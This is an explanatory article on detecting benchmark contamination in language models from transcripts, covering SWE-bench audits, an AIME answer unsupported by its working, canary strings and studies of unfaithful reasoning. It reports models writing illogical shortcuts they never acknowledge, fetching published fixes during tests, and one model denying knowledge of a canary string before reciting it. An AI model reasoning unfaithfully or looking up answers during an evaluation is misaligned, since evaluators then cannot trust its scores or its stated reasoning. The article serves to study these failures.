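# Spotting benchmark contamination through behavioral clues in model transcripts

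## What benchmark contamination is and what a transcript can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a way of marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The score is usually the share of items the model gets right. People use the score to rank models, track progress and decide where a model is fit for use. These uses all assume that the items are new to the model. Benchmark contamination occurs when the model's training data includes the questions, the answers or close copies of them.

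Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Few developers publish that text, so outsiders can seldom check whether it included a test item, but they can often study how the model behaved during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates the problem with two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other after looking at the answer key. An examiner who saw their working might be able to tell them apart.

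### How test items get into training data

The simplest route is a direct copy, when benchmark authors post their files on public sites and the programs that gather web text for training collect them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several other routes: blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups that preserve the structure of a problem; question-and-answer collections for fine-tuning (later training that adapts a general model to particular uses); and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher leaderboard rank.

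Often the item was public before the benchmark existed. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search engine for exact phrases in internet-scale text, traced some contaminated items to their origin. The items of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and SWE-bench, a collection of software bugs, came from the internet. Problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, had appeared in other benchmarks or online quizzes, and papers or blogs had quoted questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, as examples. Keeping a benchmark private does not always help. Angulo and colleagues describe a private clinical genomics test with questions written from published case reports. The test never leaked, but the reports are on the web and a model can answer from them.

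Test items can also enter training data as paraphrases or translations, which carry the same answers. The usual filter can miss these because it looks for word sequences that a training document shares with a test item (n-gram overlap). Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much test material remained in the public training data of the model Olmo 3 after its developers had tried to remove it. They found texts of equivalent content for 78% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and exact copies of about half the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark. The true shares may be higher, since the search covered all of the fine-tuning data but only 1% of the data for the model's initial training.

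Benchmark items can also reach a model through other models. Developers often train a new model on the output of an older one, a practice called distillation, and if the older model learned a benchmark's answers, the new model may learn some of them too. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) lists distillation as one way that even benchmarks with restricted access can end up in training data.

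Contamination raises scores because recalling an answer is easier than working it out, and both earn the same credit. Even a model that remembers only which file a programmer changed skips part of the task.

### SWE-bench Verified

Much of the evidence from transcripts concerns one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 tasks from 12 public Python repositories. Each task starts from a real bug report that the project's maintainers have already resolved. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must write a change that fixes the problem. It does not see the tests or the gold patch, which is the original human repair. Its change must pass two groups of hidden tests, those that fail on the unrepaired code and those that already pass on it. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that nearly half the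 tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, and that half the bug reports date from 2020 or earlier, so many of the repairs have been public for years. OpenAI warned in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that large models were likely to be contaminated on such tasks. It has since stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and explains its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

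### What a transcript contains, and who can read it

A transcript is the full record of a test run. On a SWE-bench task, it starts with the prompt, which contains the bug report. After that, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before or while answering) is mixed with tool calls, such as commands to open a file or run a program, and their results. The transcript ends with the answer, which is a change to the code.

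Evaluators normally have the full prompt, tool calls, results and answer, because their own software sends or receives them. Everyone else depends on evaluators to publish them. NIST, the US standards agency, encourages evaluators to publish this material so that third parties can spot problems, and mentions the SWE-bench repository as a place that hosts it.

The chain of thought is harder to get. Anthropic's developer page *Thinking* says that users never receive the raw text. A separate model writes a summary, which recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return only if the user asks for it. Some of these models may also refuse to set out their reasoning in the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary on request, and Google offers summaries for its Gemini models. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, by contrast, describes an interface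 that returns the chain of thought itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download and run, also exposes it, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

A summary of a model's chain of thought preserves the main ideas but may well drop a passing remark that can be the clue to contamination. In its 2026 analysis, OpenAI printed part of GPT-5.2's chain of thought on a Django task. The model mentions a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report does not explicitly ask for, and guesses that it was added to Django around version 4.1 or 4.2 (it was 4.1). An outsider running the same test would have seen that line only if the summary kept it.

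### Exposure, memory and effect on the score

A genuine clue of contamination does not by itself show that the model's score is inflated, which needs separate evidence.

Exposure means that the training data contained the item. Spiesberger and colleagues established it for ZebraLogic by searching the data, without looking at anything the model wrote. Memorization means that the model can reproduce or use the content. In an example from OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the identifier of a Django task and wrote out details of the task description and the changed lines of the gold patch. An effect on the score means that the model would have scored lower without the exposure. The recitation does not show this, because the patch replaces `$` with `\Z` at the end of two text patterns, which a capable model could probably have done unaided.

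Measuring the effect of exposure requires comparing the same model with and without it. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) does this for two open models. Singh wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four options, and used an arbitrary private association to set the correct option, so a model could not find it by reasoning. For each model and type of task, he trained two add-ons to the model's weights, each on the associations for a different half of the tasks, and compared the two on every task. Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, which is chance. Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points.

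The gains are small given that each association appeared 64 times in the training data. Even in the best case, the exposed model got almost two thirds of the tasks wrong, so heavy exposure can leave little usable memory. The exact figures should not be applied to real benchmarks, because they depend on settings such as how strongly Singh applied the add-ons, and because real items usually have answers that a model can work out.

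Nobody outside the developer can run this comparison on a commercial model, and even with open data the effect may stay uncertain. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the training stage whose data included the copied puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely cause. That is plausible, but the same stage included other training, and no version of the model went through it without the puzzles.

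A model may remember a particular question or its answer, as in the Gemini recitation (item-level memory), or only a benchmark's layout and conventions (format familiarity). After its remark about `edit_only`, GPT-5.2 predicts that hidden tests will check the new behaviour. This is true of every SWE-bench task, so the prediction is almost no evidence of whether the model had seen this one.

Familiarity with a benchmark's style of question can still raise a model's score on items it has never seen. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models, one that has seen three GSM8K-style problems and one that has seen 10,000. The next problem is new to both, but it may demand real reasoning from the first model and only pattern completion from the second. This kind of familiarity extends somewhat beyond layout to the typical content of the questions.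 Spiesberger and colleagues have experimental evidence for the effect. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On some benchmarks, performance rose by about 20% on both seen and unseen items, while related benchmarks mostly showed no gain. Benchmark-specific training can therefore contribute to a high score even when the model has no memory of individual items for a transcript to reveal.

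Finally, a model with tools can find the answer during the test rather than recall it from training, which is called run-time lookup. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, found that OpenAI's o3 had solved two of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks after fetching a newer version of the library that already contained the bug fix. But Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 found the published fix on the web in 57% of the trajectories Cursor examined. Lookup works even on a benchmark that is newer than the model. It also tends to be visible in the transcript, which shows the model's command and the result. Before treating a surprising detail as recall, reviewers should therefore check that neither the prompt nor an earlier tool result supplied it.

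### How much a clue is worth

The strength of a clue depends on how much more often it turns up when the model has met the item than when it has not. The likelihood ratio expresses this:

P(clue | item seen) / P(clue | item not seen)

To update on a transcript, a reader multiplies the odds of exposure they gave before reading it by this ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model exposed to the item produces a certain detail in 30% of runs, and an unexposed model produces it in 0.3%. The ratio is 100. A reader who began with a 20% chance of exposure (odds of 1 to 4) should move to odds of 25 to 1, or about 96%, if the detail appears. If it doesn't appear, the reader should only come down to about 15%. Its absence is weak evidence that the model is clean, because most runs of an exposed model wouldn't show it either.

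A correct answer alone is much weaker evidence of contamination. A contaminated model's probability of answering correctly cannot exceed 1, so if a model would solve 80% of such items without having seen them, the likelihood ratio for a correct answer is at most 1.25. That raises the reader's 20% estimate of contamination to at most 24%. For tasks where a model could only guess, the ratio of exposed to unexposed accuracy calculated from Singh's results ranges from 1.13 to 1.43. A correct answer is strong evidence only when an unexposed model would almost always fail.

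Rare, arbitrary details can be stronger evidence of exposure. A detail is arbitrary if many alternatives would have worked equally well and nothing in the prompt favours one of them. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions. A model's use of this name is some evidence of exposure, but not much, since the function deals with type annotations and a programmer might well choose the same name. A task in the original SWE-bench provides stronger evidence because its test requires a warning message with exact wording, including the versions in which a parameter was deprecated and will be removed. The project's developers settled on that wording in a discussion the model can't see, and OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible. A model that had never seen the message would have almost no chance of producing it, so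 the likelihood ratio is enormous.

The denominator needs some care, because "not seen" can mean different things. If later releases of the same software contain `get_annotation`, a model could learn the name from them without seeing the benchmark's own files. This distinction hardly matters for judging whether the score reflects skill, since those releases include the repaired code, which is the answer, but it matters a good deal for judging whether the developer trained on the benchmark. Multiplying the ratios of several clues can also exaggerate the case, because it treats the clues as independent, and five details from one gold patch may all come from a single memory.

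Researchers look for such clues in ordinary test runs, in what models recite when prompted, and in whether they reproduce canary strings (unique markers that benchmark authors plant in their files). They also withhold the reasoning or part of the question to see whether the model still gives the right answer. Some use language models to search whole sets of transcripts for signs of memorization.

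## Clues that appear in ordinary test runs

A model can reveal knowledge of test material during an ordinary run, without being asked to recall it. These clues have an advantage over recitation on request because the model recalled the material during the scored run, where it could have affected the result. But ordinary runs are not controlled experiments, and nearly every such clue also has a possible explanation other than contamination.

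### Knowledge the prompt did not supply

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models, for instance when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests require specific implementation details and reject other correct solutions. In another 26, the tests check for behaviour that isn't in the task description. The 31 tasks presumably come from these 82, although OpenAI does not say so.

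How suspicious a pass is depends on what the task description leaves out. One change to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate problems in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the task description covers only one of them. OpenAI often saw models fix the described problem correctly and then fail the tests for the other two. A model that passed might remember the original change, or it might have read the function closely and noticed the other problems, as a careful programmer could. Close reading helps much less when the tests require a particular name that the description doesn't give.

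The only reasoning OpenAI published from these runs comes from such a case, the Django task mentioned earlier (django-14725). GPT-5.2 mentioned the `edit_only` parameter, which the hidden tests require. It also noted that the code it was given, a development version of Django 4.1, might predate the parameter, and then wrote its change. The published excerpt omits any earlier tool results, so outsiders can't check whether any of them supplied the parameter's name.

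OpenAI concludes that the model knew Django's release notes. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the benchmark. As with `get_annotation`, a model could learn such a name from later releases of the software. The printed lines contain nothing specific to the benchmark's record of this task, such as its identifier or the name of a test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model that knows later versions of Django writes the name in 30% of runs, and one that has also seen the benchmark's files writes it in 40%. The likelihood ratio for having seen the files is then only about 1.3.

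A SWE-bench score is meant to measure how well a model repairs code from a bug report, and this report didn't mention `edit_only`. In ordinary work, knowing about it is an advantage, whatever the source. But if nobody could solve a benchmark task from its description alone, a model that solved it must have had help and would have failed without it, so the clue points to help that raised the model's score.

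The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score rose by a similar amount, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the six months before OpenAI's analysis. The comparison is rough because memory can also help with tasks that a model would sometimes solve anyway, and some of the 31 passes may not have relied on memory. OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because o3 struggled with them, and GPT-5.2 is a stronger model that may infer more from the surrounding code. OpenAI also doesn't say how many attempts GPT-5.2 made, so luck may account for a few passes. GPT-5.2's code would help settle this, because skill does not easily explain an exact match with an arbitrary name or message. However, outsiders have neither the code nor the reasoning for 30 of the 31 tasks.

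### Passing a broken task

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of similar tasks from Scale AI. It later audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks from the 731 public ones. AI agents with access to each task's code then examined these in depth, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken. In a parallel review, five software engineers looked at each suspect task, and 249 were classed as broken.

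Most of the faults make a task hard to pass honestly. Some tests enforce implementation details that the prompt does not specify. Some prompts omit requirements that a reader could not reasonably infer, or point towards the wrong behaviour. Good work from such a prompt will usually fail, so a pass is surprising and may mean that the model had already been exposed to the tests' requirements. When test coverage is low, however, even an incomplete repair passes, so success is no sign of contamination.

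OpenAI's figures allow a rough estimate of the number of surprising passes. Frontier models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and 80.3% is about 587 tasks. By the agents' count, 531 tasks are sound and another 30 have low test coverage. A model that passed all 561 of these would still need at least 26 passes on tasks whose faults should usually have made it fail. Using the engineers' labels, the minimum is 36. The real number is higher if the model failed any of the sound tasks, as it very likely did.

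These passes do not prove contamination, and OpenAI does not claim they do. In its earlier recitation probes, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorization on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified. The labels are also uncertain, since the agents and the engineers agreed on the type of fault in only 74% of cases.

A model that has not seen the original code can also pass a faulty test by accident. One task asks for code that turns the entries of a table of contents into text. The example in the prompt has one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two. A model could reproduce the second space from memory of the original code, or it might fill in a template whose chapter label happens to be empty, which leaves the spaces on both sides of the missing label. A reviewer would have to check how the code builds the line and whether the model gave any reason for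 departing from the example.

### Familiarity with a benchmark's conventions

Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks shows a few pairs of grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every cell has one of ten values, which people see as colours and models receive as whole numbers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think during an official test run. The model referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

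Gemini is unlikely to have matched ARC's colours by coincidence. A model that assigned two of ten colours to 3 and 6 at random would match ARC's choices about once in 90 tries, and most models given a grid of integers don't need colours at all. Gemini also wasn't using the familiar numbering of colours in text terminals, where 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are well represented in the model, which could recognize the format from the arrays of integers alone.

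The innocent explanation for Gemini's remark about the colour scheme is that the model had trained on public puzzles. ARC's organisers publish training tasks so that test-takers can learn the format, and keep other tasks back for official scoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 discloses training on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Anthropic first reported using only the public training tasks, and later corrected this to include the public test tasks. The official scores come from tasks the model did not train on. Every puzzle uses the same colour scheme, so a model would know it from the public set, and the remark is almost no evidence that Gemini had seen the puzzle it was solving.

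Chollet and colleagues nevertheless think this familiarity helps models on ARC. They argue that the private tasks resemble the public ones so closely that a model with enough practice on public data can do well on puzzles it has never seen. They could not tell whether this happened by accident or by design, and they could not quantify the effect on scores. Randomly renumbering the values in each puzzle would partly test this, since the rules would stay the same. A lower score would suggest that the usual numbering had helped. But the model would keep whatever it had learned about the kinds of rule ARC's designers favor, which may well matter more.

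### An answer the reasoning does not reach

Anthropic found a different kind of clue when it tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a question from the AIME mathematics competition. The question asks for the probability that a random subset of the positive divisors of 2025 is non-empty and has 2025 as its least common multiple. The answer is a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and the model must give m + n.

Since 2025 is 3⁴ × 5², it has 15 divisors, which form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. A subset has 2025 as its least common multiple if at least one member is divisible by 3⁴ and at least one by 5². Twelve of the divisors are not divisible by 3⁴, so 2¹² subsets fail the first condition. Ten are not divisible by 5², so 2¹⁰ subsets fail the second. Eight are divisible by neither, so 2⁸ subsets fail both, and the calculation has to add these back because it has subtracted them twice:

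32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904

The probability is 27,904/32,768, which reduces to 109/128, and the answer is 109 + 128 = 237.

Claude's thinking was one line factorizing 2025, and the rest of its working was in the answer. The model attached 2¹² and 2¹⁰ to the wrong conditions, but this didn't affect the result because it subtracted both, and it arrived at 27,904. It then wrongly subtracted 1 for the empty set, which contains no multiple of 3⁴ or 5² and so had already been excluded. This left 27,903, which is odd and therefore has no factor in common with 32,768. On these figures the answer should have been 60,671, but the model wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237.

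Luck is very unlikely to explain this, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries. A model that has learned the AIME format might reject 60,671 as too large, but the format alone would not lead it to 237.

The model may, however, have worked out the answer without writing the steps, since language models do some of their computation between one written word and the next. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff describe tests of 14 models on 43 benchmarks, with prompts and output formats that prevented written reasoning. They estimate that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, succeeds half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and that this span has doubled roughly every year. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus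 4.5, the model in the AIME transcript, solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer at once, and 51% when the prompt also contained irrelevant filler, such as a run of numbers.

In the AIME transcript, the model had little left to compute silently. Its answer already contained the correct count, 27,904, so it only had to disregard its mistaken subtraction, divide both numbers by 256 and add the results. A person could do that in well under three minutes. However, the measurements of silent computation may partly reflect memory, since Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test factual recall.

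Either memory or silent computation could explain the answer in the transcript. Replacing 2025 with a number that has a different pattern of prime factors would help distinguish them, because a model that computed silently could still be right, while a model that relied on memory might write 237 again.

Anthropic investigated more directly by searching its training data. It found that rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models had survived its filters, partly because documents with unusual formatting can escape them. The timing also fits, since the 2025 competition took place in February and the model's web data run to May. Anthropic doesn't say whether this question was among the material it found, but the results make memory the more likely explanation. The odd sum was useful here mainly as a reason to search the training data, which only the developer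 could do.

The effect on the score is unknown. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 92.77% on the 2025 competition without tools, and Anthropic says contamination may have inflated the figure. The year's two exams have 30 questions in total, so one recalled answer is worth about three percentage points. The model scored 100% with Python. A short program can check all 32,768 subsets in this question, so a model with Python has little need to recall the answer.

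This clue was visible only because the model worked carelessly. If Claude had reduced 27,904/32,768 and written 109 + 128, the transcript would have shown no sign of contamination, whether or not the model remembered the answer. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) also argues that visible reasoning can hide memorization. *LogitTrace* (2025) gives an example of a model that received only a few keywords from a question and still wrote a full chain of thought and the right answer.

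Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for a similar pattern, in which a model makes a mistake in one step and silently corrects it in a later one. They gave five models every problem in GSM8K, MATH (a set of competition problems), and the mathematics and physics parts of MMLU (a broad collection of exam questions). A judge model flagged the pattern in at most 0.12% of correct answers on GSM8K and between 0.44% and 2.07% on MATH. The researchers attributed these cases to likely contamination because all the datasets were public before the models' training ended and two models could recite details of old competition problems. However, they did not repeat the search on new problems.

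One of the paper's examples suggests a more ordinary cause. In a GSM8K question, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o called the number left y and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if the basket is empty. Two steps later it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140, and from there it solved the problem correctly. This looks like a slip of notation, because the transcript contains the right calculation, which is enough to explain the answer. The AIME transcript is a much stronger clue because no chain of written steps leads to 237.

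### Illogical shortcuts in hard mathematics

Arcuschin and colleagues also studied models that skip the hard part of a proof. In what they call an unfaithful illogical shortcut, the model takes a clearly illogical step toward its answer and never acknowledges it. A model that had memorized the answer might well write such steps to fill the gap.

The problems came from the Putnam, a very difficult competition for university students. From a standard collection of 326 problems, the researchers kept the 215 whose answers are hard to guess. They tested one ordinary model and one "thinking" model, which reasons at length before it answers, from each of three developers. They discarded wrong answers, because a bad step on the way to a wrong answer is probably just a mistake. A judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about individual steps, such as whether the step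 makes an obviously invalid deduction and whether an acknowledgment of the error appears later in the solution. A researcher then read every solution that met all the criteria.

The ordinary version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet took such shortcuts in 13 of its 69 correct solutions (18.8%), and the thinking version in 5 of 114 (4.4%). The rates were lower for DeepSeek's models, at 3.7% for V3 (ordinary) and 1.2% for R1 (thinking). The paper gives 8.7% for Alibaba's Qwen 72B and 2.4% for its QwQ, but it appears to have divided each model's count by the other's total. Based on the paper's counts, the rates should be about 24% (10 of 41) and 1% (1 of 115).

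All these rates depend on which model does the judging. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged 24 of the 69 solutions from the ordinary Claude, compared with 13 for the original judge.

The researchers tested whether contamination was a cause. They ran the ordinary Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 10 problems from the December 2024 Putnam, which took place after the model's training data ended. The judge flagged 17 cases, and a human reviewer confirmed 14 of them. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude tried a single example for n = 2, which failed. It then gave the correct answer, n = 1, claiming that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, though it had done no such examination. The model probably generalized from one failure and happened to be right.

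Shortcuts therefore occur without contamination, although the experiment cannot rule out that contamination makes them more common. Testing this would require comparing the rate on new problems with the 18.8% rate on old ones. The paper does not allow a reliable comparison because it reports 91 correct solutions to the new problems, but 10 problems with five attempts each can yield at most 50.

A smaller experiment in the same paper provides evidence against memory as the usual cause of the shortcuts. The researchers took the 13 old problems on which the ordinary Claude had used a confirmed shortcut and ran each one twice more. Claude used shortcuts in 17 of the 26 new attempts, but only 5 of those 17 reached the correct answer, compared with 8 of the 9 attempts without a shortcut. If the model had been using shortcuts to hide that it remembered the answers, most of the attempts with shortcuts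 should have been correct. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the shortcuts are mostly guesses. They looked like knowledge in the main study because the researchers had kept only the guesses that turned out to be right.

### Short reasoning and stated recall

A model that remembers an answer has less to work out, so its reasoning might be unusually short. The reasoning might also include a remark such as "I recall this problem". The single line of thinking in the AIME transcript is consistent with the first sign. But nobody seems to have tested directly whether either sign predicts exposure, using benchmark questions that a model is known to have seen or not seen.

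Many things besides contamination affect the length of a model's reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) analyses 6,023 responses from a small DeepSeek model. The wrong answers contained twice as many "thinking tokens", words such as "wait" and "hmm", as the right ones. A short chain of thought may therefore mean only that the question was easy for the model. Settings also have a large effect. Chollet and colleagues describe an ARC puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

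A model that scores just as well when it reasons less has not necessarily memorized the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same with and without extended thinking on SWE-bench Verified (80.6% and 80.9%) and also on SWE-bench Pro (51.6% and 52.0%), even though OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro. A likelier reason than memorization is that a model can reason in other ways during a coding task, by running programs and reading the results.

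Hu, Shang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *When Reasoning Leaks Membership*. They tried to tell from a model's reasoning whether the model had been trained on a given passage. They had four models predict the next word of 6,112 passages from books and 1,605 from scientific papers. Some of the passages were probably in the training data, and the rest were published after May 2025.

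Simple clues worked poorly. Counting hesitation words barely beat chance on the books and did slightly worse than chance on the papers. Having a separate language model rate how certain the reasoning sounded worked a little better on the books, but no better than chance on the papers.

Hu and colleagues then built a subtler measure. They collected the models' reasoning about 50 well-known proverbs, which the models could finish from memory, and 50 vague invented sentences, which they could not. An encoder turned each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The line between the two groups' averages served as a scale from recall to guesswork. Before placing new reasoning on this scale, the method subtracts whatever merely repeats the passage, which matters because much of a model's writing restates the text it was given.

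At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of new passages, this measure caught 18% of the training passages from papers and 25% of those from books, giving likelihood ratios of about 3.7 and 5. Such a flag would raise a 20% chance of exposure to roughly 50%, which is useful but far from decisive. The measure separated old works from new ones much better when the researchers pooled the passages from each book or paper. Pooling a weak signal across a benchmark's questions might likewise show that a model had trained on the benchmark, even if the signal could not establish whether the model had seen any one question.

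It is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary test runs. The main prompt encouraged the models to recall whether they had seen the passage, which no normal benchmark does. Book passages also differ from test questions, which a model can solve without remembering them. And since every passage outside the training data was recent, the measure may partly reflect the difference between older, well-known writing and new writing. Detection would be harder still for most outsiders, who see only a summary of the reasoning. In one comparison, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of new passages, replacing detailed reasoning with a condensed summary cut the share of training passages caught from 33% to 5%, which is no better than chance.

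Explicit statements of recall are weak evidence by themselves. In one of the study's examples, Claude read a passage from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in which the Mock Turtle sighs and wipes his eyes. The model recognized the scene and knew what was coming in the chapter. But after writing "If I recall correctly", it added only that the Mock Turtle stays rather melancholy, which anyone could have guessed from the passage. Reviewers can use a detail that they can check and that the prompt did not supply. In the lines that OpenAI printed, GPT-5.2 gave such a detail, `edit_only`, without ever claiming to remember the Django task.

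## Canary strings and other markers planted in a benchmark

The `edit_only` remark and the odd sum in the AIME transcript were lucky finds. Benchmark makers can rely less on luck by planting details that a model would be very unlikely to produce without exposure to the benchmark. The oldest such marker is the canary string, a long random string in the benchmark's files. Newer markers change how an exposed model answers the questions or predicts their wording.

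### How a canary string works

The practice of planting canary strings in benchmarks began with BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models that appeared in 2022. According to the essay *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, its makers wanted every task and any discussion of the benchmark to include the same hexadecimal string. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove every document that contains it, without needing to recognize the tasks.

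*BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good practice in benchmark design, adds a second use. If a developer did not remove the documents, outsiders may be able to find out by asking the finished model for the string. These strings, called globally unique identifiers, have more than 10³⁶ possible values, so a model that writes one correctly has not guessed it. The guide recommends putting the string in the main evaluation code and in every prompt and data file. Alternatively, benchmark makers can encrypt the test files and publish the key, so web crawlers collect only unreadable text. Ordinary compression is less safe because some crawlers unpack compressed files.

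Many later benchmarks extended the BIG-bench string with characters of their own, so a developer who filtered only for the original string would also remove these benchmarks, even without having heard of them. But *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that MMLU, MATH, HellaSwag (a test of common sense) and ARC have no canary. ARC here is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles.

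Some recent benchmarks combine a canary with other safeguards. *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests models on language teaching, publishes a canary and also holds back a comparable set of items for later audits. Unlike a canary, the held-back items can help show whether a model does better on the published ones.

Deciding whether a model has reproduced a canary takes some care. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, first searches a transcript for the exact string, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. It then looks for near misses by counting the single-character edits needed to turn the model's text into the canary. The second step needs a strict threshold because most of this canary's 28 characters spell the benchmark's name and the word "canary", and only the last six look random. A model that got the name and "canary" right but made up the ending would still match 79%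 of the string.

The makers attach the same string to the public files and to every item in a private part of the benchmark. If a model can reproduce the string and its developer never had access to the public files, the private part has leaked. But outsiders seldom know which public files a developer's crawler collected. A separate string for the private items would remove this ambiguity.

### Models that reproduce the BIG-bench string

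*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models that can reproduce the string, and adds two from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The essay itself does not describe the prompts or specify whether web search was off. There seem to be no published tests of models released in 2026.

Web search matters because a model can use it to look up a canary string at run time. In a 2024 test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the tester began on Meta's own chat site, where the model searched the web after the second prompt. The tester then moved to a site that compares models, hoping it allowed no outside tools, and asked what a canary string is and then whether the model knew the BIG-bench one. Llama replied that it was familiar with the idea but had no specific knowledge of that string. When the tester suggested that it might know the value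 after all and asked it to try, Llama gave the correct string.

The same tester also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which made up a canary string. The model mostly recognized BIG-bench when the tester used the name's usual capitalization, but it described a benchmark that does not exist when the tester wrote the name in all capitals.

For GPT-4, there is evidence beyond the canary string. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a short blog post relaying other people's findings, reports a test of GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before its training as an assistant. The testers tried 19 BIG-bench tasks, and the model perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of them, including the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the original ARC-AGI puzzles.

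### What reproduction proves

A model that writes the string correctly, without a search tool or the string in its prompt, must have learned it in training. This is strong evidence that some training document contained the string, but that document may not have contained any test items, since the string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation. Other benchmarks have borrowed the string, so the model may have learned it from one of those instead of BIG-bench. It could also have learned the string from another model's output.

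Commentators often claim more than this. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) says an unexpected canary strongly indicates that a model has memorized parts of its training data "rather than learning to generalize". It does indicate memorization, but a model can memorize a string and still be good at solving new problems. The post on jmason.ie goes further, saying that training on the test data explains why models do so well on benchmarks. The recalled code does show that GPT-4-base was exposed to benchmark material as well as the string. But the code covers only four tasks and need not include the answers, and the test did not compare scores with and without the exposure. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the post reports only the string.

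### Why failure to reproduce it proves little

A model may have trained on the test items and still be unable to reproduce the canary string. Someone who copies a question into a quiz or a blog post has no reason to include the string. A developer could also delete the string and keep the rest of the document, either to tidy the text or to hide the contamination.

The string may also have appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments at OpenAI, found that even the number of appearances is a poor guide to whether a model has learned a string. The researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks mixed with planted records, each containing a secret code. In one set of experiments, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b learned to classify requests from bank customers, and the planted records also required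 it to give a four-digit reference. The researchers then hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigned to each.

When the training prompt displayed the code, the model learned to copy it from the prompt. After 64 appearances of each record, the true code typically ranked no higher than about 4,350th, close to the 5,000th place expected by chance. The true code typically ranked first after 16 appearances when the prompt hid it, because the model then had to connect the code with the rest of the record.

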